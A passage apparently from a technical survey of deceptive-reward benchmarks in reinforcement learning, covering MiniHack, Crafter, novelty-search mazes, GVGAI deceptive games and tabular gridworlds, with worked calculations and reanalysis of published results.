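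The 2021 experiments tested three methods on navigation tasks: a standard learner, the same learner with RND, and the same learner with RIDE. All three solved a key-and-locked-door task in a 5 × 5 room, but none solved the 15 × 15 version. The baselines also got no reward on the hardest river crossing, where the agent must push boulders into water while avoiding lava and monsters.

MazeExplore is the clearest deceptive task in MiniHack. The agent first comes to a staircase, which gives a reward of 1. A second maze then leads to a room where eating the apples gives 0.5. The best plan is to walk past the stairs, eat the apples and come back, for a total of 1.5. The staircase is a near distractor, although its reward is the larger one, and taking it first is an irreversible choice because it rules out the apples. The apples stay hidden until the agent reaches their room, even in versions that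 show it the rest of the map.

The discount factor can remove this deception without any change to the level. Suppose the detour takes d extra steps and the apples are halfway. The detour is worthwhile if

0.5γ^(d/2) + γ^d > 1

With γ = 0.999, the value Samvelyan and colleagues used, taking the detour gives a higher discounted return than taking the stairs immediately if the detour is at most 494 steps long. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 49 steps. If the detour is longer, an agent that takes the stairs immediately is maximising its discounted return, even though its score is lower. A benchmark of this kind needs to report the length of the detour as well as the rewards.

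### Crafter and Craftax

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft. It generates a new map of forests, caves, water and lava for each episode, and tests whether an agent can work through a long chain of dependent goals while staying alive. There are 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, making a stone pickaxe and finding a diamond, and the agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. It also loses 0.1 for each health point lost and gains 0.1 for each one recovered.

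Because each achievement gives a reward only once per episode, an agent cannot keep earning rewards by collecting wood. Many early achievements are also necessary for later ones. The agent needs wood to make a table, a table to make a pickaxe, and a pickaxe to collect stone. The early rewards therefore mostly guide the agent toward later achievements and are unlikely to leave it stuck on a poor strategy.

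An agent can still stop improving after the easy achievements, because the next one may require a long sequence of unrewarded actions in a dangerous cave. This is mainly a problem of sparse rewards, and the danger adds only a small penalty. A character has at most nine health points, and losing all of them lowers the reward by 0.9, which is less than the reward for one achievement. An agent that has already collected the easy achievements therefore risks little reward by entering the cave.

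Iron creates one small trap. An agent with a single piece can make either a sword or a pickaxe, but only the iron pickaxe can mine diamonds, so making the sword first delays a further reward. This is at most a weak near distractor, because both tools give the same reward of 1 and the agent can look for more iron.

Crafter's official score gives rare achievements more weight than the reward does. If sᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i, the score is

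S = exp( (1/22) Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Raising the success rate on one achievement from 0% to 10% adds about 2.4 to the sum of logarithms, while raising another from 80% to 90% adds about 0.12. Both changes add the same amount to the average reward. An agent that maximises the reward therefore has less incentive to pursue rare achievements than one that maximises the score.

Craftax is a much faster version of Crafter that adds a larger game. Its designers reported in 2024 that PPO reached about 90% of the maximum reward under the original rules after a billion steps. In 2025, an agent from Google DeepMind passed the human expert average of 65% after a million steps. It trained partly on experience generated by a learned model of the game.

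The larger game has nine floors, more achievements and higher rewards for the harder ones. The designers found that existing exploration methods made little progress on it. The higher rewards don't make the later achievements easier to discover, and an agent must survive deeper floors to reach them. As in the original, most early achievements are useful steps toward the later ones rather than alternatives to them.

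### XLand-MiniGrid

In XLand-MiniGrid, the generator changes the rules as well as the layout. A task might require the agent to put an object next to a wall, but that object appears only after the agent brings two others together. The agent isn't told the goal or the rules and has several attempts at the same task to work them out. The benchmark therefore tests whether an agent can experiment in early attempts and use what it learns in later ones. Its library includes sets of a million or more tasks.

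The agent receives a reward, calculated with MiniGrid's formula, only when it reaches the goal. The generator can add objects and rules called distractors, but they carry no reward, so they are not distractor rewards in the sense used here. They can still cause irreversible mistakes. There is only one of each object, so if a distractor rule uses up an object the agent needs, the attempt can become impossible to complete. However, no reward encourages the agent to trigger that rule.

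### A level with adjustable deception

These generators could also control how deceptive a task is. A MiniHack *description file* specifies a level in a short text format. The following example defines a corridor of 25 cells, with a fountain at the left end and a sink at the right:

```
MAZE: "two_prizes", ' '
FLAGS: premapped
GEOMETRY: center, center
MAP
.........................
ENDMAP
REGION: (0,0,24,0), lit, "ordinary"
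BRANCH: (3,0,3,0), (4,0,4,0)
FOUNTAIN: (0,0)
SINK: (24,0)
```

The BRANCH line starts the agent three steps from the fountain and 21 from the sink. The rewards go in a separate piece of Python code:

```
rewards = RewardManager()
rewards.add_location_event("fountain", reward=0.2, terminal_sufficient=True)
rewards.add_location_event("sink", reward=1, terminal_sufficient=True)
```

Either prize ends the episode, which requires setting terminal_sufficient=True. By default, MiniHack's reward code continues the episode until the agent has collected both prizes, so an agent could take the fountain's reward and still go on to the sink, and the two would no longer compete. The corridor also needs to stay visible, because a location event checks whether the named feature has disappeared from the screen. This normally means that the agent is standing on it, but a sink hidden in the dark would give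 its reward immediately. A version with hidden prizes could use map coordinates instead.

The distance to the sink has a large effect on the deception. Suppose the agent can only move left or right and the time limit is generous. If it starts a steps from the fountain and b steps from the sink, random play reaches the sink first with probability a/(a + b). Now suppose the agent has learned to prefer left everywhere and acts at random one time in ten. It moves left with probability 0.95 and right with probability 0.05, a ratio of 19 to 1. Its chance of reaching the sink first is

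(19ᵃ − 1) / (19ᵃ⁺ᵇ − 1)

With the fountain three steps away, this gives:

| Steps to the sink | Random play | After learning to prefer left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6,860 |
| 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 47 million |
| 12 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2.2 quadrillion |
| 21 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 7 × 10²⁶ |

At 21 steps, the larger prize is easy to find by chance, but practically impossible once the agent has settled on the smaller one. Unlike Deep Sea, the corridor is hard mainly because of what the agent learns.

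An experiment should include a control level in which the fountain still ends the episode but gives no reward. Random play has the same chance of reaching the sink in both levels. If a learning agent reaches it less often when the fountain pays 0.2, the difference is due to the distractor and not to the distance. Other settings add the remaining patterns:

| Setting to vary | Change to the level | Pattern |
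|---|---|---|
| Size of the near prize | Raise the fountain's reward from 0 towards 1 | Near distractor |
| Cost of each step | Raise the time penalty, which is normally 0 for steps that advance the clock | Cost along the good path |
| Whether the near prize ends the episode | Switch terminal_sufficient on or off for the fountain | Irreversible choice |
| Value of the near prize over time | Use a custom reward function that makes the fountain pay 2 after turn 50 | Reward whose value changes |
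| Amount of lava | Widen the corridor, turn a chosen share of its floor into lava, then draw a random safe path through it | Danger around the best solution |

Researchers should change one setting at a time and check that the intended policy is still the best. In the basic corridor, with equal discounting for every step, this requires γ¹⁸ > 0.2, because the sink is 18 steps further than the fountain. This holds for γ = 0.99 but not γ = 0.9. The generator can also draw a new length for each episode and vary the starting cell to stop the agent from memorising one corridor.

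A program could search for the most deceptive settings. Samvelyan and colleagues tested PAIRED, a method that trains one network to design levels and two agents to play them. The designer is trained to find levels where the second agent earns much more than the first. In the corridor, it would score 0.8 for a level where the first agent took the fountain's reward and the second reached the sink. In their experiment, the designer could place only walls, lava, monsters, locked doors, the goal and the agent's starting position. It would also need to control a second, smaller reward to create a distractor like the fountain.

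## Mazes and arcade games built to mislead

In the two-prize corridor, a smaller prize misleads the agent. A maze with a single goal can also mislead an agent if the reward is closeness to the goal and a wall blocks the direct path, as with the four-legged robot behind a barrier. Once the agent reaches the wall, every route to the goal first takes the agent farther from the goal.

Researchers who evolve neural networks designed mazes like this to defeat methods that follow improving scores, and later built similar traps for simulated robots. Anderson and colleagues instead wrote small arcade games, each aimed at a particular assumption.

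### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, used a robot in a two-dimensional maze. Six sensors measure the distance to the nearest wall in different directions, and four more indicate the direction of the goal. A neural network turns these readings into two forces, one that turns the robot and one that drives it. The robot has 400 steps, and its fitness is

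f = 300 − d

where d is its distance from the goal at the end. NEAT, a genetic algorithm for neural networks, evolves a population of 250 of them. It starts with small networks and gradually adds nodes and connections.

Suppose a dead end lets the robot get within 20 units of the goal, while the correct route first takes it to a point 100 units from the goal. A robot that runs out of time in the dead end scores 280, and one that has reached the halfway point of the correct route scores 200, so NEAT is more likely to breed from the first.

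Novelty search keeps the same algorithm but replaces the fitness with a measure of how unusual the robot's behaviour is:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions of other robots, and k is 15. These neighbours come from the current population and an archive of earlier robots, most of which were added because their positions were new at the time. If many robots have already ended in the dead end, another one there might be only 2 units from its neighbours on average, while the robot halfway along the correct route might be 60 units from its own. Novelty search therefore gives the second robot a higher score, without using the goal's location.

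Lehman and Stanley compared the two methods on a medium and a hard map, with NEAT using random scores as a control. They ran each method 40 times on each map, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

| What NEAT selects for | Medium map solved | Hard map solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The random-score control tests whether following the reward lowers the chance of success. On the medium map, selecting for closeness solved the maze in every run and random scores did so in about half, so the reward clearly helps overall despite the dead ends. Selecting for closeness is slower than selecting for novelty, needing 56,334 evaluations on average compared with 18,274. On the hard map, selecting for closeness succeeded in 3 runs and random scores in 4. The reward there is therefore useless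 to this algorithm, but the difference is too small to show whether it is harmful.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a looser definition, under which a problem is deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm does not solve it in a reasonable time. That would include some problems whose rewards are uninformative rather than misleading.

In the same paper, Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls from the hard map. Novelty search then solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and selecting for closeness solved it in 2. Robots could now leave the maze and score as novel by wandering off in slightly different directions, without learning to get around walls. The walls of the enclosed map limit where a robot can end up, so the search soon runs out of easy ways to be different. On the enclosed hard map, novelty search still succeeded in all 40 runs when its archive had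 room for only 250 past robots.

Two hand-drawn maps are a narrow test. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) generated mazes automatically and kept 60 that met two conditions. A search that selected for closeness to the goal had to find no solution, and one that combined novelty with local competition had to find at least one in repeated attempts. The second condition removes mazes that may be impossible, but it also favours mazes that suit this kind of method. Even so, many were barely solvable, with 1 success out of 50 in 20 mazes and 50 out of 50 in one. The set was put online as an open testbed.

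### Barriers for simulated robots

The robot in the maze only has to steer, but the simulated humanoid in *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) must also learn to walk. Its reward is the distance it travels forward. A short distance in front of it is a small three-sided enclosure, with the open side facing the humanoid. Walking straight ahead earns reward until the humanoid is inside the enclosure, and to get any further it has to walk around.

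Their baseline was an evolution strategy (ES). It makes thousands of slightly altered copies of a network, runs each one, and moves the network's weights towards the copies that earned the most. Conti and colleagues compared this with three versions that reward novelty, again measured by the robot's final position. These are the median rewards over ten runs:

| Method | What it follows | Reward with the enclosure |
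|---|---|---|
| ES | Reward only | 5.3 |
| NS-ES | Novelty only | 16.5 |
| NSR-ES | Reward and novelty equally | 31.2 |
| NSRA-ES | Reward at first, and more novelty when progress stops | 37.1 |

ES got stuck in the enclosure in every run, although it could learn to walk. On open ground, with a reward for walking in any direction, it scored 8,099, significantly more than NS-ES (6,011) and NSR-ES (6,757). The two tasks use different reward functions, so their scores are not comparable, but the change in ranking suggests that ES fails because of the enclosure. The open-ground scores also show that seeking novelty reduces performance when there is no trap to escape.

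NSRA-ES is designed to use novelty only when necessary. It starts with a weight of 1 on reward and 0 on novelty. Whenever 50 generations pass without a new best score, it moves 0.05 from reward to novelty, and it moves 0.05 back whenever it reaches a new best score.

The speed of this adjustment mattered on the Atari game *Seaquest*, where the player commands a submarine with limited air. ES learned to dive to the bottom and shoot fish without ever surfacing, for a median score of 960. Surfacing gives up points for a while but allows the game to continue. NSR-ES learned to surface and scored 2,330, but NSRA-ES remained at 960. The runs lasted 200 generations, so the weight on reward could fall only to 0.8. When Conti and colleagues let the weight change every 10 generations, NSRA-ES did as well as NSR-ES. DQN scored 4,163 without any reward for novelty, so not every algorithm gets stuck where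 ES did.

*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization*, the source of the four-legged robot behind a barrier, also includes a simpler version in which the agent is a point moving in two dimensions. The agent is penalized at every step for its distance from the goal, so whether the reward is deceptive depends on the length of the episode. Suppose the penalty for waiting at the wall is 5 per step, while going around takes 20 steps with an average penalty of 8, after which the agent stays at the goal with no penalty. The detour's total penalty is 160, so it is better than waiting only if the episode lasts more than 32 steps. In a shorter episode, stopping at the wall is the best policy and the reward is not deceptive. The actual episodes last 50 steps for the point and 400 for the robot, and the paper treats total rewards above −800 and −5,000 respectively as evidence that the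 agent avoided the wall.

The paper's method, Behavior-Guided Evolution Strategies (BGES), rewards a policy for behaving differently from its recent predecessors. It compares distributions of behaviour rather than single final positions, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match another. In a comparison with NSR-ES, ordinary ES and NoisyNet-TRPO, a policy-learning method that uses NoisyNets, only BGES reached the goal in both tasks over five runs of each. With the wall in place, ordinary ES did not even learn to make the robot walk forward.

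BGES's success still depended on how its designers described behaviour. With the point agent, BGES got past the wall when the description was the final position or the rewards still to come at each step, but failed when it was the list of all positions visited. The robot needed the reward-based description to learn to walk.

### Quality-diversity benchmarks

Quality-diversity algorithms look for many different policies that are each good of their kind. MAP-Elites, a common example, divides possible behaviours into cells and keeps the best policy found in each. If the cells are areas of a maze, a policy that takes the robot halfway around a wall is compared only with policies that end in the same area. The algorithm keeps it even if a policy that ends in the dead end has a much higher reward, and later policies can build on it.

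Chalumeau, Flajolet and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems*, proposed three existing tasks as a standard test for such algorithms:

- In Point-Maze, a point has 200 steps to get past two walls to an exit. It moves at most 0.1 in each direction per step, in a maze 2 units wide. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the exit, and the episode ends when the point arrives.
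- In Ant-Maze, a four-legged robot has 3,000 steps to cross a maze 75 units wide, with the same kind of reward.
- In Ant-Trap, the same robot has 1,000 steps to run forward as fast as possible, but starts facing a trap. The reward is its forward speed, adjusted for the effort it uses, plus a bonus for surviving.

The results come from the paper that introduced QD-PG, *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020). QD-PG and PGA-ME combine MAP-Elites with gradient steps towards higher reward, and QD-PG adds steps towards novelty. SAC and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning methods for continuous movements. The table gives medians over five runs.

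| Method | Point-Maze, total reward | Ant-Maze, closest distance to the goal | Ant-Trap, total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| QD-PG | −24 | 1 | 1,540 |
| PGA-ME | −126 | 18 | 1,455 |
| RND | −102 | 31 | 1,014 |
| SAC | −126 | 26 | 1,075 |
| TD3 | −129 | 35 | 1,131 |

In Point-Maze, a total reward of −126 over 200 steps means an average distance of 0.63 from the exit, which is consistent with the point spending most of its time stuck behind a wall. In Ant-Maze, Chalumeau and colleagues take a distance below 25 to mean that the robot got around all the walls, so by that measure PGA-ME got around them but didn't reach the goal. Ant-Trap scores are harder to interpret because they include a survival bonus, which is 1 per step in the standard version of this robot. If Ant-Trap uses the same value, an agent could earn about 1,000 by staying upright, and RND, SAC and TD3 earned little more than that.

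RND explored all of Point-Maze in only some runs. This is evidence that an exploration bonus can help an agent get past a barrier but is not always enough.

The algorithms differed even more in how much experience they needed than in their scores. QD-PG reached the Ant-Maze goal after 84 million steps, while NSRA-ES needed 21 billion, 250 times as many. NSR-ES never reached the goal, though it had escaped the enclosure in the humanoid task.

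At least one method solves each of the three tasks. *Efficient Exploration using Model-Based Quality-Diversity with Gradients* (2022) also uses all three, and Mhammedi and Cohan have since tested GowU on an AntMaze task. It is less clear whether an agent can get around a wall without help from its designer. In these tasks, QD-PG and PGA-ME sort policies by final position, which is what an agent has to vary to get out of a dead end. RND did not have this information and presumably looked for novelty in the robot's whole state, where an unfamiliar arrangement of the legs is as new as an unfamiliar part of the maze. A fairer comparison would give information about position to every method or to none. On the 2011 evidence, the maze without outer walls also remains a challenge for novelty search, even with a sensible description of behaviour.

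### Six deceptive games

A barrier task tests one kind of mistake, in which the agent keeps moving towards a goal it cannot reach directly. Anderson and colleagues wrote games for all three of their traps (greed, smoothness and generality) in the General Video Game AI (GVGAI) framework, a collection of small arcade games with a yearly competition. The competition tests programs on games they have not seen before, so their designers can't tailor them to a particular game. The main games and their rewards in the 2018 study are:

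| Game | Easy reward | Better strategy | Deceptive patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | Nearby coins, worth 1 point each | Take the other path, which has more coins; a wall closes behind the agent on either path | Near distractor, irreversible choice |
| DeceptiZelda | A key and a nearby exit, worth 1 point each | Pass a corridor of deadly spiders to an exit worth 10 | Near distractor, irreversible choice, danger around the best solution |
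| SisterSaviour | Kill three hostages for 2 points each | Rescue them for 1 point each, which makes it possible to defeat scorpions worth 14 each | Near distractor, irreversible choice, cost along the good path |
| Flower | Pick a seed at once for 0 points or a little later for a few | Wait until the flower is worth 10 | Reward whose value changes |
| Invest | Collect coins and keep them | Pay 3, 5 or 7 points to an investor and later receive 8, 10 or 15 | Cost along the good path |
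| WaferThinMints | Eat mints for 1 point each | Stop after nine, because the tenth is fatal | Reward whose value changes |

Together, the games contain all five patterns. SisterSaviour has the largest difference between the two strategies. Killing all three hostages earns 6 points, but the agent can then never defeat the scorpions and loses the game. Rescuing all three earns only 3 points but lets the agent defeat two scorpions, which brings the total to 31.

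Some games have several levels. The second level of DeceptiCoins adds piranhas that chase the agent, and in the third, the way out is blocked if the agent takes too many coins. The second level of DeceptiZelda replaces the distant exit with a hoard of coins, so the agent has to go past the spiders and come back. WaferThinMints has one level where the agent survives until time runs out, and another with an exit that wins the game immediately.

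### The 2018 test of planning agents

Anderson and colleagues ran 36 programs ten times each on every level. All the programs were planners, which can simulate the results of their actions before choosing one. A run counted as a success if the program took what the study calls the rational path. In most games this meant reaching a set score, such as 20 points in SisterSaviour or 30 in Flower. In Invest, the program had to make at least one successful investment and not lose the game.

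| Level | Successful runs out of 360 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 116 | 32% |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 79 | 22% |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 138 | 38% |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | 4 | 1% |
| DeceptiZelda 2 | 13 | 4% |
| SisterSaviour | 14 | 4% |
| Flower | 133 | 37% |
| Invest | 124 | 34% |
| WaferThinMints, no exit | 235 | 65% |
| WaferThinMints, with an exit | 48 | 13% |

On DeceptiZelda 1, only three programs ever succeeded, and none did so more than twice. These low numbers could reflect ordinary difficulty rather than deception. A program may have tried the dangerous corridor and died there, or avoided it after correctly predicting that it would not survive. The study would have needed a version without the easy exit to check whether the programs failed because of the spiders.

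SisterSaviour has the same gap, since defeating scorpions also takes skill. Only four programs succeeded, the best in 6 of its 10 runs. In a second experiment, which brought some programs up to 20 runs, two tree-search programs succeeded 12 and 9 times, while the five programs based on genetic algorithms succeeded once in total. Genetic algorithms did relatively well on the second level of DeceptiZelda, so being good at one deceptive game did not make a program good at another.

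The two mint levels come closest to a controlled experiment. Both let the agent collect nine mints safely, but adding an exit cut the number of successes from 235 to 48 and the number of programs that succeeded at least once from 26 to 8. Anderson and colleagues explain that many programs took an immediate win instead of collecting more points first. The effect is strong, but part of it may come from how the programs were designed. If a program is built to rank a win above any number of points, leaving early is not a mistake under its own objective, and the study scores it on a different one.

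Anderson and colleagues also use the mints to look for programs that generalise. Three programs that did reasonably well elsewhere succeeded only once in 30 combined runs on the level without an exit. They suggest that the programs had formed a rule that mints are good. That is possible, but a basic greedy search, which has no such rules, also failed in all ten of its runs. Failure on this level is therefore weak evidence of generalisation without a closer look at what each program did.

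### The 2019 test of a learning agent

*Superstition in the Network* tested four of the games on A2C, which learns from the screen and cannot simulate its actions in advance. Its authors trained five agents per game for five million frames each. In earlier trials with twenty million frames, the agents had usually settled on a strategy within two million. The study also ran six planners, and evaluated every method about 150 times on each game. These are the average scores for A2C and four of the planners:

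| Game | A2C | A* | Monte Carlo tree search | Return42 | YBCriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | 5.0 | 3.36 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 2 | 3.79 | 3.54 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeceptiCoins 3 | 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Invest | 69.6 | 17.53 | 3.5 | 190.12 | 10.91 |
| Flower | 228.86 | 604.99 | 392.73 | 329.73 | 300.73 |
| WaferThinMints | −6.21 | 1.92 | 5.73 | −2.66 | 5.2 |

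Return42 and YBCriber are competition programs that combine several methods and learn about a game while they play it.

In this study, the three levels of DeceptiCoins present the same choice at increasing sizes. A2C learned to take the better path in the first level and, after a longer search, usually did so in the second. In the third, the increase in size alone was enough to make it settle on the nearby coins. A new agent starts next to the easy path, so it is likely to find that path first, as in the six-step corridor.

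The failure in Flower is different because the agent had already visited the places where it could earn more. At first, A2C found the flowers slowly, which gave them time to grow. Its score rose as it learned where they were, but dropped once it found a route to all of them and became so fast that they no longer had time to grow.

Speed does not have to be harmful in a game like this. If a flower gained value steadily from the moment it was planted, picking it twice at 5 points would be as good as picking it once at 10. The problem arises when growth starts slowly. Suppose a flower is worth nothing for 10 steps and then gains 1 point per step, up to 10:

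| Steps between visits | Points per visit | Points per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.25 |

An agent that collects flowers every 40 steps gains points by shortening that interval until it reaches 20 steps, but loses points if it goes any faster, so its earlier lesson that faster routes are better no longer holds. A* averaged more than twice A2C's score, but the paper warns against taking this as a sign that planners understood the game, since some may just have been slow at collecting flowers.

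In Invest, training lowered the agent's score before raising it. An untrained agent wandered into all three investors, called bankers in this study, and earned a fairly high score by accident. Each payment to a banker reduced the score immediately, and the repayment came much later. A2C therefore learned to avoid the bankers one by one, starting with the one that took longest to repay. This meets the practical test for a deceptive reward, because learning from the early rewards made the agent less likely to make profitable investments.

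All five agents later returned to the green banker, which takes 3 points and repays 5 after 30 time steps. But each time after paying it, they walked to a far corner, waited there, and walked back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The walk took about as long as the repayment, so the reward arrived when the agents were in the corner. They apparently learned to associate the reward with paying the banker and then touching the corner. The paper compares this to pigeons that repeated whatever they had happened to be doing when an automatic feeder gave them food, which the psychologist B. F. Skinner called superstition.

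Walking to the corner may also have helped the agent predict when the payment would come, but an agent standing next to the banker could have reinvested sooner. The agent lost even more points through its choice of banker. The green banker yields a profit of 2 points every 30 steps, the red one 8 every 60, and the blue one 5 every 90. Ignoring walking time, an agent that used all three continuously would earn about 0.26 points per step. The green banker alone provides 0.07, or roughly a quarter of that.

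A2C did worst on WaferThinMints, although its training had not fully converged. An agent that dies loses 20 points, so one that has eaten nine mints and then eats a tenth ends with about −11. A2C's average of −6.21 therefore means it died in more than half of its games. Videos showed the agents rushing to the room with the first mints, eating them, and then trying to avoid the rest until they were trapped. They had apparently learned that mints become dangerous, but not that it is safer to wait and eat them near the end.

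### Comparing the two studies

The 2018 study counts runs that pass a threshold, while the 2019 study reports average scores, and some of the rules changed in between:

| Game | 2018 rules | 2019 rules |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins | Later levels add enemies | Later levels are larger |
| Invest | The green investor repays 8 points, and repayments come after a random delay | The green banker repays 5 points, and each banker has a fixed delay |
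| WaferThinMints | The tenth mint is fatal | Death also costs 20 points, and a waiter keeps placing mints at random |

The fixed delays in Invest made walking to the corner a reliable way to time the payment. With the random delays used in 2018, A2C might not have learned this behavior, but it would also have had more trouble linking the payment to the investment. The 2019 version of WaferThinMints is harder because the waiter can place a mint on the agent's square and force it to eat.

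Differences in time and information also limit the comparison between A2C and the planners. GVGAI gives a planner only 40 milliseconds to choose each action, which forces it to be somewhat greedy. In the 2019 version of Invest, a planner that can simulate 20 steps predicts the loss of 3 points but not the gain of 5 points after 30 steps. With more time, the same planner could look beyond the repayment and might invest. Its score therefore reflects the time limit as much as the algorithm. A2C has no such limit on its training, but it has to discover the rules, which the planner is given.

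*Superstition in the Network* also did not test an exploration bonus. A2C learned from each game's rewards alone and found new strategies only through randomness in its actions. A bonus for unfamiliar states might well have helped in the third level of DeceptiCoins, where the agent needed to spend more time on the other path. It seems less likely to have solved Flower, because the agent visited every flower and needed to learn to wait. Testing both games with RND would show whether the two kinds of failure need different remedies.

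Other researchers have apparently reused the games only occasionally. *Ensemble Decision Systems for General Video Game Playing* (2019) used 28 of the 122 single-player games then in the framework, including Invest and several other deceptive games, but it combined planners instead of testing learning agents. The Australian National University's research portal lists 22 citations for the 2018 paper by Anderson and colleagues, which is few for a benchmark.

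## Tabular gridworlds with distractor rewards

The deceptive arcade games combine misleading rewards with enemies and time limits, so it is often unclear why an agent failed. Parisi and colleagues used tasks small enough for an agent to store its value estimates in a table, and tested whether strategies that solve Deep Sea still work when there is a smaller reward near the start. Two of their six main tasks, Deep Sea and a taxi task, come from earlier research, and they designed the other four.

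### The tasks

In the taxi task, the agent drives around a grid, collects up to three passengers and takes them to a flag. Delivering one passenger earns a reward of 1, two earns 3, and all three earns 15. The episode ends when the taxi reaches the flag, even with no passengers, so an agent that drops off one passenger cannot go back for the others. An agent that has only delivered one or two passengers cannot infer from those rewards that the third is worth another 12.

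The deep gridworld combines a path with small penalties, like Deep Sea's, with two distractors. The agent starts next to the entrance of a corridor with a treasure worth 2 at the far end. Each puddle in the corridor carries a penalty of 0.01, and the distractors, two treasures worth 1 each, lie beside the entrance. Unlike in Deep Sea, the agent can recover from a wrong move, because it can walk back to the entrance after stepping out of the corridor. The episode ends only when the agent takes a treasure.

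In the last three tasks, every step gives a reward of -0.01, and any treasure or large penalty ends the episode. The toy gridworld has a single treasure and no distractors, so it serves as a control. The prison gridworld has treasures worth 1, 2 and 5, and one cell next to the best treasure is almost impossible to leave. The wall gridworld is much larger, at 50 by 50 cells. Treasures worth 3, 15 and 22 and three penalties of 15 are near the start. A wall with one narrow gap separates this area from treasures worth 500 and 10,000.

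| Task | Steps in the best route | Steps in a short episode | Deceptive patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 29 | 33 | Near distractor, irreversible choice |
| Deep gridworld | 11 | 55 | Near distractor, cost along the good path, irreversible choice |
| Toy gridworld | 9 | 11 | None |
| Prison gridworld | 9 | 11 | Near distractor, irreversible choice, danger around the best solution |
| Wall gridworld | 135 | 330 | Near distractor, irreversible choice |

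Parisi and colleagues say that the penalty of 0.01 per step further discourages exploration. That is plausible once the agent has found a treasure, because ending the episode stops the penalties. Before then, the penalty may encourage exploration. It applies to every action, so if the value table starts at zero, each action the agent has tried looks slightly worse than those it hasn't. In the six-step corridor, by contrast, only moves to the right had a penalty.

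### Nine strategies

The study compared nine exploration strategies. Two are versions of a new method, the visitation value. Three use ensembles of Q-tables: Bootstrapped Q-learning, a version with priors, and one that picks a new ensemble member at every step instead of every episode. The others are UCB, a count-based bonus, epsilon-greedy and random play.

Each strategy ran with 20 random seeds in each condition. Episodes were either short or twice as long, except in Deep Sea, where the length is fixed. The table that guided exploration started either at zero or at an optimistic value. A second table always started at zero, learned from the task's rewards alone and supplied the greedy policy for testing. These are the percentages of states visited with short episodes and a table that starts at zero:

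| Strategy | Deep Sea | Taxi | Deep gridworld | Prison | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitation value, both versions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ensemble with priors | 99.9 | 69.6 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 9.4 |
| Ensemble without priors | 99.8 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 64.4 | 6.4 |
| Ensemble, new member each step | 63.3 | 22.4 | 63.7 | 54.8 | 12.6 |
| UCB | 55.7 | 31.2 | 92.2 | 80.8 | 24.7 |
| Count-based bonus | 85.7 | 74.6 | 95.5 | 85.9 | 45.2 |
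| Epsilon-greedy | 57.7 | 29.6 | 74.4 | 58.4 | 38.2 |
| Random play | 58.6 | 29.6 | 92.5 | 77.0 | 65.3 |

The agent using an ensemble with priors solved Deep Sea in every run, but it visited less than a tenth of the gridworld with a wall. Only the agent using the visitation value got past the wall.

Random play is a useful control because it ignores rewards when it acts, so they can't mislead its exploration. In the toy gridworld, random play and epsilon-greedy both visited about 97% of the states and learned to reach the treasure in 9 of 20 runs. In the prison and wall gridworlds, epsilon-greedy visited far fewer states than random play, and in the wall gridworld the ensembles visited even fewer than epsilon-greedy. By the practical test for deception, these rewards mislead epsilon-greedy and the ensembles, because learning from them makes the agents less likely to reach better rewards.

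An agent can settle for even a tiny distractor reward. In one experiment, Parisi and colleagues gave the agent a single uninterrupted run of 200,000 steps on a chain of states. Waiting in the first state earned 0.00000001 per step, and waiting in the last earned 1. An epsilon-greedy agent soon settled on the first state. When the table of action values starts at zero, any positive reward, however small, makes an action look better than one the agent hasn't tried.

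### What the success scores measure

Parisi and colleagues also report a "success" percentage, which they describe as the number of runs that learned the best policy. That description can't be right for the deep gridworld, where several strategies scored 56.88% with no variation between runs, because 56.88% of 20 runs is about 11.4 runs.

The number makes sense as the final policy's discounted return, as a percentage of the best possible return. With γ = 0.99, an agent that collects a treasure of 1 with its third action has a return of 0.99², or 0.9801. The best route reaches the treasure of 2 with the eleventh action, after nine puddles:

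2 × 0.99¹⁰ − 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹) = 1.7231

Dividing 0.9801 by 1.7231 gives 56.88%. A score of 56.88 ± 0 therefore means that every run ended at one of the distractors.

This reading also makes it possible to recover the number of successful runs. Each run that learned the best route adds 43.12/20, or 2.156 points, to the average:

| Strategy in the deep gridworld | Reported score | Runs that learned the best route |
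|---|---|---|
| Visitation value, both versions | 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Count-based bonus | 69.81 | 6 of 20 |
| Ensemble without priors | 63.35 | 3 of 20 |
| Ensemble with priors | 59.03 | 1 of 20 |
| UCB, epsilon-greedy, random play | 56.88 | 0 of 20 |

The results come out as whole numbers of runs, which is strong evidence for the interpretation.

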